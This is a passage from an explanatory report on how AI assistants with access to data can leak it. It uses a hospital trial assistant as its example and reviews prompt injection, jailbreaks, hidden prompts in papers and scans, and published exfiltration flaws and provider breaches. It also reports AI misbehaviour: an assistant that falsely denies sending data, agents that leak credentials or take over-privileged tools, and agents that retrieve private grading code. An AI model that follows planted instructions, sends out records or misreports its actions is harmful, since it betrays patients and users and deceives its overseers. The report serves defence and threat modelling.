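The trial assistant's connections need careful sorting for the same reason. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) suggests a way to do this in its example of an email assistant. It treats tools that fetch contacts and drafts as trusted, because the email program manages that data itself, and tools that read incoming messages and attachments as untrusted, because strangers can write that content. Applying this distinction to the hospital gives the following result.

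| Connection | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial database, read only | Yes, 5,000 participants | Possibly, in free-text notes or uploaded letters | No |
| Email, read only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web search | No | Yes | Yes, through search terms and page requests |
| Chat window | Yes, in the answers | Only if the coordinator pastes it in | Only if it loads outside images or shows outside links |

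The database, email and web search each lack at least one of the three properties, but together they have all three. An administrator who reviewed the connectors one at a time could therefore approve every one without noticing the combined risk. Willison recommends removing one property altogether, and in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta* he says the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. At the hospital, that would mean turning off web search and preventing the chat window from loading or linking to outside addresses.

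Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. The rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state (alter something, such as a database entry) or communicate externally. If a task needs all three within one context window, Meta says a person must approve the agent's actions or some other reliable check must take place.

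The two tests can give different results. Suppose the hospital turns off web search and blocks every other way for the assistant to send data out, but lets it edit the trial database. The assistant would pass Willison's test because stolen data would have no way out. Meta's rule would still require supervision, since an outside email could cause the assistant to change a participant's record. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomes the rule's coverage of such changes and acknowledges that his earlier test covers only data theft.

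Meta's rule is also more flexible because it applies to a session, and an agent can change configuration partway through. An agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records. The coordinator could use this sequence to look up travel guidance for participants before turning to their entries. Starting a fresh session protects less reliably if the assistant saves notes between sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks in which planted content enters an agent's memory through an ordinary interaction and affects its behaviour later.

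Neither test covers disclosure to the user who asked. A coordinator who looks up a neighbour needs no planted text or outside connection, so an assistant with access only to the trial database would pass both tests and still answer. The tests also don't stop a supplier from receiving prompts or one customer's data from appearing in another's session. Meta says that its rule is not sufficient against excessive privileges or agents' mistakes, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The tests are good at finding one serious kind of attack, but a hospital can't treat a pass as general clearance.

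### When a permitted disclosure is still wrong

Judging the coordinator's search for a neighbour requires a standard other than permission. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that information should move in ways that suit the setting it came from and follow that setting's norms. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a textbook chapter for social researchers, observes that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

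The theory of contextual integrity describes each flow of information by five features: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle (Nissenbaum, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*). The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent to a particular study. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies the theory to document retrieval by language models and counts a flow as proper only if all five features fit the norms.

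When the assistant gives the coordinator a participant's telephone number to arrange a visit, all five features fit. If the coordinator wants the number for a private reason, the first four are unchanged, but the fifth no longer fits because the participant did not give the trial the number for that purpose. If the assistant sends a reminder that mentions the participant's psychiatric history to a relative who helps with travel, a different feature, the information type, does not fit. File permissions usually record who may open which files, but seldom why or what may happen to the information next.

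Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested in *CI-Work* whether agents respect such norms when nobody is attacking them. They built 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an agent retrieved some information that the recipient needed and some that the recipient should not get, normally four items of each kind, and then wrote to the recipient. The agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on which of the nine models was used.

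DeepSeek-R1's figure, the lowest, is less impressive because the model passed on only 53% of the information the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. The data were synthetic, another language model judged the results, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The results do show that an agent with legitimate access can send too much even when the request is honest.

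Contextual integrity is difficult to apply because someone has to supply the norms. *Privacy Conductor* describes earlier work that derived them from legislation or from surveys of what people consider appropriate. This is easier for a clinical trial, because its protocol and consent forms already specify many purposes and recipients. But a consent form that predates the assistant may not mention sending entries to an AI supplier, and the hospital would then have to decide whether participants would regard that as part of running the trial.

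### Measuring excess access

The positions and tests help to establish whether a disclosure could happen. The number of records within reach affects how bad it could be. Excess access is the set of reachable records that the task does not need:

excess access = reachable records − needed records

For the coordinator's reminders, this is 5,000 − 12 = 4,988 participants, or 99.8% of the entries the assistant can read.

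Such a large excess is not unusual in computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one supplier's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Agents can add to the problem by choosing a tool with more privilege when a more limited one would suffice. In tests across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did this in over 30% of cases.

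A related measure in *OverAct* (2026) divides the number of tools an agent called by the minimum number it needed. Excess access instead measures what the agent could read before it did anything. The trial assistant might call a single database tool and get a perfect score of 1 on the *OverAct* measure, even if that tool opens all 5,000 entries. *OverAct* cautions that ratios also grow quickly when the task is small. For 12 reminders, the trial assistant can reach about 417 times as many participants as it needs, and for one reminder it can reach 5,000 times as many, but the excess rises only from 4,988 to 4,999.

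Counting participants treats a visit date and a genome as equal, and it ignores fields in the 12 needed entries that a reminder doesn't need. It also leaves out the coordinator's inbox, where it's harder to say what a task needs. *Privacy Conductor* notes that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will touch. Next week's 12 participants will also be different people, and over a year the coordinator may have good reason to open most of the 5,000 entries.

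Access to records the assistant doesn't need matters more for some positions than for others. An outsider who takes control of the assistant could steal these 4,988 entries, which are most of the records it can reach, and a prying coordinator could look up the people in them. A supplier receives only the entries that enter the context window, so it gets the extra entries only if the assistant retrieves them. Even if the assistant could access only the records of the 12 participants it needs, it could still send the wrong information about them.

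## How do prompt injection and jailbreaks lead to disclosure?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks lead to disclosure by changing what an assistant does with access it already has. Prompt injection is input that a model follows as an instruction, against the operator's or the user's intent. A jailbreak is a request designed to make a model do what it was trained or instructed to refuse. Both work because a model relies on learned tendencies to determine whose instructions to follow and which requests to refuse, and other text can override those tendencies.

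### One sequence of text

The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved text as one sequence, with markers that show where each part came from. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions take priority over the user's. The model should use text from connectors and other tools to inform its answer, but should not follow instructions in that text.

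The markers that label retrieved text are part of the same sequence as everything else the model reads. An operating system can refuse to open a locked file, but nothing comparable stops a model from obeying a sentence marked as retrieved text; the model has only learned that it usually shouldn't. According to David C, a model always predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and has no built-in way to distinguish data from instructions.

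Sometimes the text alone doesn't show whether it is information or a request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an operator who forbids an assistant to share project details outside the company. An outsider then emails to ask for a release date. The question is information to report if the user has asked for a summary of new emails, but if the user has asked the assistant to reply to them, it becomes a request that conflicts with the operator's rule. Any filter would need the user's instructions to classify that email correctly.

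### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that use the query language SQL. A carelessly written website builds each query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Attackers have extracted entire databases this way.

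Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database treats that text only as a value, so none of it can run as a command.

A database query can include a blank whose contents are always treated as data, but a language model has no equivalent. An operator can put a paper between markers and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model processes the markers, the warning and the paper in the same way. The warning makes the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the paper, but does not rule it out. The model also has to interpret the paper to summarise it, whereas a database can store a surname without interpreting it.

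David C concludes that organisations may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

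### Why models confuse sources

Research from early 2025 found that models were bad at prioritizing instructions by source, even when nobody was attacking them. In *Control Illusion* (2025), models followed a single instruction 74.8% to 90.8% of the time if nothing contradicted it. When the operator's and user's instructions conflicted, GPT-4o prioritized the right one in only 40.8% of responses on average, and larger models did not consistently do better. *IHEval* (2025) found that reminding models which sources took priority did not noticeably improve their performance.

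*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to tell sources apart had partly learned the shortcut of giving special authority to whatever came nearest the start of the text. They became much worse at separating sources when other text came before the operator's main instruction.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also found that position mattered, in a larger experiment that gave 14 openly available models conflicting but harmless instructions, such as different ways to write field names in a file. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models favoured the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models favoured the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

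Placing instructions in the message reserved for the operator gave them little protection. When an operator instruction at the start conflicted with later text, every Qwen model tested followed the later text in most cases, although OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator when they took an action. When the task was to choose a tool or write a file, the instruction was followed less often in the operator's message than in a labelled user message with the same wording. The models mentioned a conflict in at most 3% of replies, so a user would seldom learn about it.

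Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, marked identical passages as coming from different sources and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker's effect on the models' internal activity. They then marked real users' messages as tool output. The classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model. The models represented messages that sounded like a user as user text, even though they were marked as tool output.

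This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, 2% succeeded in the group where the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. The researchers examined the internal activity of only four models, all of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may differ.

Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation gets longer. Kariyappa and Suh told Google's Gemma 4 model to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. The model followed the original rule 61.7% of the time when there was one unrelated exchange in between, and never when there were eight. When asked only to check for a conflict, it was almost always right, but it did not apply that knowledge while answering. A confidentiality rule could weaken in the same way during a long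 analysis session.

Style, position and distance all affect which text a model follows, and their effects vary between models, so these findings don't yield a single rule. An operator can't assume that a model will follow an instruction just because it comes first or carries the right marker.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but they can involve different attackers and give the data to different people.

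| | Who acts | What the text overrides | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user, by typing | The operator's instructions | Usually the user |
| Indirect injection | Someone who can write or alter content that the assistant reads | The user's or operator's intent | Anyone the attacker can direct the data to |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | The model's trained refusals or its rules | Usually the user |

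These categories overlap. A user who imitates the operator to get past a refusal is attempting both a direct injection and a jailbreak, and planted text can contain a jailbreak too. The distinction is still useful for working out whom an organisation has to worry about. A hospital that trusts all its staff may have little to fear from direct injection, but it is still exposed to indirect injection if its assistant reads outside email.

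A jailbreak can change what the model writes, but it doesn't change which records the assistant's account can open. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example lets trial participants ask the assistant about their own visits. If the assistant can read all 5,000 entries and only an instruction limits it to discussing one person at a time, a participant who gets past that instruction can obtain other people's entries. If the software gives each chat access to only one participant's entry, the same jailbreak can't expose the other entries, because they can't enter the context window. A jailbreak can still expose text the model memorised during training, because the model can reproduce that text without access to a database.

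Kariyappa and Suh describe a case in which the operator included an invented access code in the model's instructions and told it never to reveal the code. When the user asked the model to describe its instructions, it included the code in its answer, even though its written reasoning had correctly noted that the answer must not contain it. The model could reveal the code only because the operator had put it in the context window.

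### From planted text to lost records

An indirect injection that discloses records has five stages:

outside content arrives → the assistant retrieves it → the model treats it as an instruction → the assistant reads records → data leave

At the hospital, the content might be an email from a stranger to the trial coordinator. The email does no harm just by arriving, and it may sit in the inbox for weeks before a request from the coordinator leads the assistant to retrieve it. The attacker may not control when this happens or know whether it has.

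In the third stage, the model either treats the email as information or follows the instructions in it. If it follows them, the assistant becomes a confused deputy and queries the trial database under the coordinator's account. Finally, some of what the assistant has read goes to a place where the attacker can collect it.

Only the third stage is a malfunction. The other four are ordinary work for an assistant that reads email, looks up participants and communicates with other systems, so the attack is hard to spot in a log. But every stage must succeed for the attack to work, and the hospital can control several of them with conventional software, whatever the model does. If the hospital doesn't, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

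Data can leave by four broad routes. The simplest is the visible answer, which reaches an outsider only if it appears somewhere they can see it, such as a shared channel or a document that the user passes on. The assistant can also put information into a request to an outside address, such as a web search. If it can send messages, it can send one to the wrong person. If it can write to a shared folder, code repository or notebook, other people can read what it leaves there, perhaps much later. Security researchers have reported flaws in commercial assistants that involved several of these routes.

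### Text from strangers as working material

A company could reduce its exposure by limiting an assistant to documents its own staff wrote, but a research assistant would then lose much of its purpose. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes scientists handing literature searches, coding and data processing to agents, and lists prompt injection and adversarial retrieved content among eight technical limitations of this approach.

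Researchers also want material from people they have never heard of, such as an important preprint from an unknown group, so limiting the assistant to trusted authors would exclude some of what it is supposed to find. Peer review offers little reassurance, because reviewers assess the visible science and don't normally look for text that only software can read.

Some of this material consists of instructions that a scientist wants the assistant to follow, such as the sample preparation steps in a methods section or the installation steps in a code package. An agent asked to reproduce a published analysis has to follow a stranger's instructions when they belong to the analysis and ignore any that don't, which is harder than ignoring every instruction in a document. Reproducing an analysis on a laboratory's own data also brings the outside material and the sensitive records into the same session.

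### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some scientific papers already contain hidden instructions to AI systems. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding them in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in computer science, with lead authors from 14 institutions (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*). The authors had written instructions for any AI reviewer to judge the paper favourably, in text that was practically invisible to people but readable by software.

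Other counts gave similar results. *Nature* found 18 such preprints with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also found 18, all on the preprint server arXiv. The same searches found none in published papers or on four other servers, including medRxiv and SSRN. Lin calls the count a lower bound because authors can include the text during review and remove it before the manuscript becomes public.

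Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a neutral instruction could have served as a trap, but the instructions used were consistently requests for praise.

A recent case fits Lin's suspicion about removal. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a hidden instruction inside a figure in an SSRN preprint. The journal version doesn't contain the instruction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

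Retraction Watch reports that a paper published in a biomechanics journal also contained a hidden instruction of this kind. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The practice has therefore spread beyond computer science, though we can't tell from these two papers how common it is.

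*PhantomLint* (2025) reports that people have also hidden such text in CVs, theses, blog posts and personal websites. Their purposes range from winning a job recommendation to revealing that someone has used AI on the document.

It is less certain that the authors who sought good reviews benefited. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden instructions from the preprints. The model included criticism despite being told to leave it out, and it praised the paper just as readily without the instruction. In Lin's own test, hidden text made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Hidden text did change reviews in other controlled studies, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant.

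Conference organisers have provided better evidence about everyday use by adopting the technique themselves. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in every submitted paper that asked any AI system to include certain telltale phrases in its review. They identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they weren't supposed to, and rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, for violations of the conference's AI policy. The figures come from The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), which also reports that NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, has done the same. NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because doing so breaches confidentiality.

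The ICML result shows that assistants in ordinary use in 2026 followed instructions their users had neither written nor noticed. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used an assistant that ignored the instructions. The instructions were also harmless, and a model that adds a phrase to a review might still refuse to send out a patient's record.

The hidden instructions in the preprints were meant to obtain favourable reviews, not data. That is easier for an attacker because the instructions only have to change the assistant's visible answer. To obtain records, the attacker would also need the assistant to have access to them and a way to receive them. The preprints therefore show that strangers can place instructions in the material that research assistants read, but they are not evidence that anyone has stolen research records this way.

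### The oncology image study and what followed

Hidden instructions can also reach a hospital in medical images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that interpret both images and text. They wrote that nobody had previously investigated prompt injection in medicine.

The researchers used anonymised images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, with three images of each of six kinds, including CT scans, ultrasound and tissue under a microscope. They asked each model to describe the image, first without and then with an instruction to ignore the cancer. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it, and made some versions hard for a person to see. They ran every version three times, for a total of 594 attacks across four models.

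| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models' diagnoses were unreliable even without an attack, but the added instruction made all four models much worse. The researchers then tried telling the models to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first, and doing both. None of these defenses worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8% of scenarios.

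The attack targeted diagnoses and took no data, but an instruction in a scan could instead target patient records if the assistant that reads the scan can also open them. The instruction could get in because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside imaging providers, on discs or through servers, and staff have no reason to suspect that a scan contains commands.

All four models date from 2024, and newer ones resist simple attacks better. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing an ordinary planted command to send out a private file. Across 100 attempts, with no refinement between tries, most of the OpenAI models they tested sent the file 0% to 2% of the time, and one sent it 26% of the time. But an attack designed to exploit the models' confusion about sources succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly learned to recognise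 familiar attacks, without learning to tell who was giving the instruction.

The two experiments used different tasks, so comparing their percentages can't show how much safer medical image models have become. But the experiments do suggest that if a hospital repeated the 2025 attacks on a current model and they failed, it would learn little about how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

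## Which leaks and vulnerabilities in deployed assistants have been made public?

Since June 2025, security researchers have shown, in attacks they staged themselves, that planted text could make assistants from Microsoft, Salesforce, Superhuman, Atlassian, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI disclose private data. Criminals have also stolen the contents of prompts, but in the best-documented thefts they broke into companies that run the models rather than tricking an assistant.

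### Planted text in workplace assistants

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security made public in June 2025. An outsider only had to send an email, and the recipient didn't need to open it. If the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved that email, text planted in it could make Copilot send out material from the recipient's messages and files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

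Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a similar flaw, made public in January 2026, in Superhuman's email assistant. Asking the assistant to summarize recent mail could expose the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. The security company PromptArmor found the flaw, and Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

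Superhuman's app could contact only approved outside addresses, but an outsider could collect data through one of them. Researchers found the same kind of weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025 and in Anthropic's Claude Cowork in January 2026. In Agentforce, Noma Security planted text in a sales enquiry and obtained the email addresses of other potential customers once an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted addresses. In Cowork, any file the agent could access was at risk. A list of approved addresses protects records only if no outsider can receive data at any of them, which is hard to guarantee when the list includes large services that anyone can join.

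In May, Willison described a different vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without asking for approval, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. An administrator reviewing the agent's permissions would probably have worried about messages to strangers, not messages to the user.

In August 2026, PromptArmor published a flaw in Rovo, the agent Atlassian offers with its project-tracking software Jira and document system Confluence. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user only had to upload a document with hidden text and ask Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo then sent tickets and documents to the attacker's website without asking for approval. The attacker could take anything Rovo could read, including data from connected systems. A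 user who reopened the chat later would see sensible suggestions about the tickets and no trace of the theft.

The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because Rovo could still open web pages. A hospital that relied on such a setting would need to test whether it blocks such attacks. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, then did not answer its follow-ups for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

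xAI was no quicker with its Grok assistant. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, describes a demonstration by the company Adversa AI, in which a user asked Grok to summarise a web page. Grok gave away the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The researchers had concealed their instructions from the checks that screen incoming text. They reported the flaw in June, and because xAI had still not acted in August, they withheld the full details. The same method made Google's Gemini produce content it would normally refuse, but the researchers did not report any theft of data from it. Google has only partly fixed the problem.

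Some makers have responded to reports of leaks by saying that the behaviour is intended or already known. Google told one researcher that a leak in its coding tool Antigravity was intended behaviour. By November 2025, it listed data theft through prompt injection among the tool's known issues, for which it pays no reward. The maker of Cursor, another coding tool, also called a reported leak a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content, which a scientist searching the literature can hardly do.

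### Four flaws in ChatGPT

More of this research covers ChatGPT than any other product here. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, some of which could expose private information about users saved in ChatGPT's memory. Four later cases, all from 2026, had different causes.

The vulnerability closest to medical research became public on 30 March. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet, had a hidden outbound channel. A malicious prompt or a malicious GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share) could use it to send out a user's messages and uploaded files.

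To demonstrate this, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and asked for guidance, the GPT sent the patient's identity and its medical assessment to a server the researchers controlled, according to Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security*. When the user asked whether it had sent any data to outsiders, the assistant said it had not, so a user can't investigate a suspected leak by questioning the assistant. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself and had finished deploying a fix on 20 February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

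In September, Check Point published a flaw in ChatGPT that could expose one customer's data to another. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate container, a sealed-off computing environment, but containers belonging to different accounts all got software from the same internal service. The researchers turned that service into a hidden channel between two accounts, through which the attacker's session could obtain the victim's conversation history, files and data from connected apps.

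In one test, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). The victim only had to continue the conversation and saw a normal reply. The only sign was a label beside the reply, which ChatGPT recorded only after it had read the data. OpenAI has taken the shared internal service involved out of use. Check Point traces the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the same service and says it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in.

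In the Gmail test, the attacker was another customer but reached the data through the victim's own permissions. The test therefore combined two attacker positions that an organisation might examine separately in its threat model. A hospital that removed every excess permission from its accounts could still be exposed to a flaw of this kind, because the weak point was in the supplier's system. Fewer permissions would still have reduced the amount of data the attacker could take.

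Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, describes how the company Parameter took over ChatGPT accounts through a fault in the website, without needing to fool a model. Anyone who opened a shared conversation while signed in could expose their private chats and files to the person who had shared it. OpenAI rated the report P1 for severity, fixed the fault on 26 October and paid a $5,000 reward. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers the reward rather low for such a serious fault.

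The fourth case, in November, concerned Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts ChatGPT to make data theft harder. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that specially made content could bypass the restrictions and send out chat data. The fault was in the feature that displays small web pages inside a chat, a feature that was also involved in Parameter's attack. OpenAI has fixed this fault too.

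### Exposures that needed no planted text

A software error can disable a safeguard as completely as an attacker can. In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had been summarising emails labelled confidential, despite customer policies that should have prevented it. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, which makes the fault much less serious than a theft. But a research office may rely on such labels to keep letters from trial participants out of an assistant, and the labels would not have done so during the fault.

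Agents can also publish data on their own. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that AI agents left screenshots with sensitive company data where outsiders could find them. A screenshot taken to document a software problem can easily include a patient table open in the same window. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents retrieved private grading code from the company's research computers.

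Real thefts have mostly happened at inference providers, the companies that run models and return their answers. A customer may not know which provider handles a prompt. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a November 2026 breach at the provider Fireworks AI exposed customer data and some chats from Notion's AI assistant. Fireworks had already disclosed one earlier security incident. Scientists who keep meeting notes in Notion could be affected by a breach at a company they have never dealt with.

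That month an intruder also exploited a flaw in the software that the provider NEAR AI used to run models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users, along with the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. On 8 November, the intruder could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in confidential mode, which customers presumably chose for their most sensitive work. NEAR AI closed the access, replaced the affected credentials and fixed the flaw.

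Together AI's own coding agent put a credential into a public code repository, and the credential gave access to a private store of sampled customer prompts. The company had collected the samples on a few days in June and July while testing its software. An outsider downloaded them before the company withdrew the credential, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The company says it was authorised to collect the samples, so it had not obviously broken a retention promise, but any customers who assumed that their prompts were deleted after the answer were wrong.

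### Two million planted secrets

Providers usually find it hard to tell whether anyone has copied a prompt, because the original stays where it was. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026) of the industrial security company Dragos reports sending about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026, each with its own fake secrets as bait to detect copying. Some of the secrets were web links, and others were working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud computing accounts that recorded every login.

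Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt or a copy of it. Moore's team could then tell which model and service the prompt had been sent to, and under which privacy setting.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dates to mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add users. The same servers were handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

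In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, under which the provider should not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing. The largest breach may explain why the setting offers so little protection against an intruder. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that some stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the attacker had the prompts before any rule about storage could apply. Nobody has confirmed this as the cause, and Dragos has not named the providers.

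Other people read the planted secrets without breaking in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and collected their customers' prompts. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Between July and October, an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory fetched links from over half the prompts that its models received from Dragos, and from about two-thirds of those with a setting against data collection or retention. Someone posted one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy of the full prompt.

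A link fetched by a machine is weaker evidence of misuse than a stolen key, because security software often checks links automatically. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave this kind of explanation on 24 November in response to an announcement by OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers. According to the Chinese-language news summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including requests with the Zero Data Retention setting, then stored the links and opened some of them. MiniMax switched off the monitoring for the routes it had identified, deleted the stored links, and found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had received prompts or answers. Automatic checks would not explain a link that people opened from a workplace chat, but neither MiniMax nor Dragos has said whether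 MiniMax is the unnamed laboratory.

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models). Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter added that the research had not shown any breach of its own systems and that it had notified every customer who might be affected. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether they are the three that Dragos found.

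The experiment is the strongest public evidence that strangers read prompts, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Dragos sent two million prompts, and far fewer were stolen. Dragos could also detect a theft only if the thief used the keys planted as bait, so someone who copied prompts for the trial results in them and ignored the keys would have gone unnoticed.

The findings matter most to a laboratory that builds its own assistant on rented models, particularly through a service like OpenRouter, where each intermediary can see the full prompt. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred that passed through a system it could not identify. It considers the least exposed option to be sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model, though that company can still be breached.

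### The cases compared

| Case | Data within reach | What the user did | Response | Demonstration or theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), June 2025 | Messages and files | Asked an ordinary question | Fixed | Demonstration by Aim Security |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Potential customers' email addresses | Asked about a sales enquiry | Fixed | Demonstration by Noma Security |
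| Superhuman, January 2026 | Emails | Asked for a summary of recent mail | Fixed | Demonstration by PromptArmor |
| ChatGPT, March 2026 | Messages and uploaded files | Entered a malicious prompt or used a malicious GPT | Fixed before publication | Demonstration by Check Point Research |
| Atlassian Rovo, August 2026 | Tickets, documents and connected data | Uploaded a file and asked for help with tickets | No fix by publication | Demonstration by PromptArmor |
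| Grok, August 2026 | Name, location and conversation history | Asked for a summary of a web page | No action by publication | Demonstration by Adversa AI |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Conversations, files and connected apps | Continued a conversation | Shared service retired | Demonstration by Check Point Research |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Private chats and files | Opened a shared link | Fixed | Demonstration by Parameter |
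| Three unnamed providers, July to November 2026 | Prompts | Sent a prompt | Unaware until Dragos told them | Theft |
| Together AI, November 2026 | Samples of prompts from June and July | Sent a prompt | Credential withdrawn | Theft |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | Account details and the chat history of 18 agents | Used the service | Fixed | Theft |

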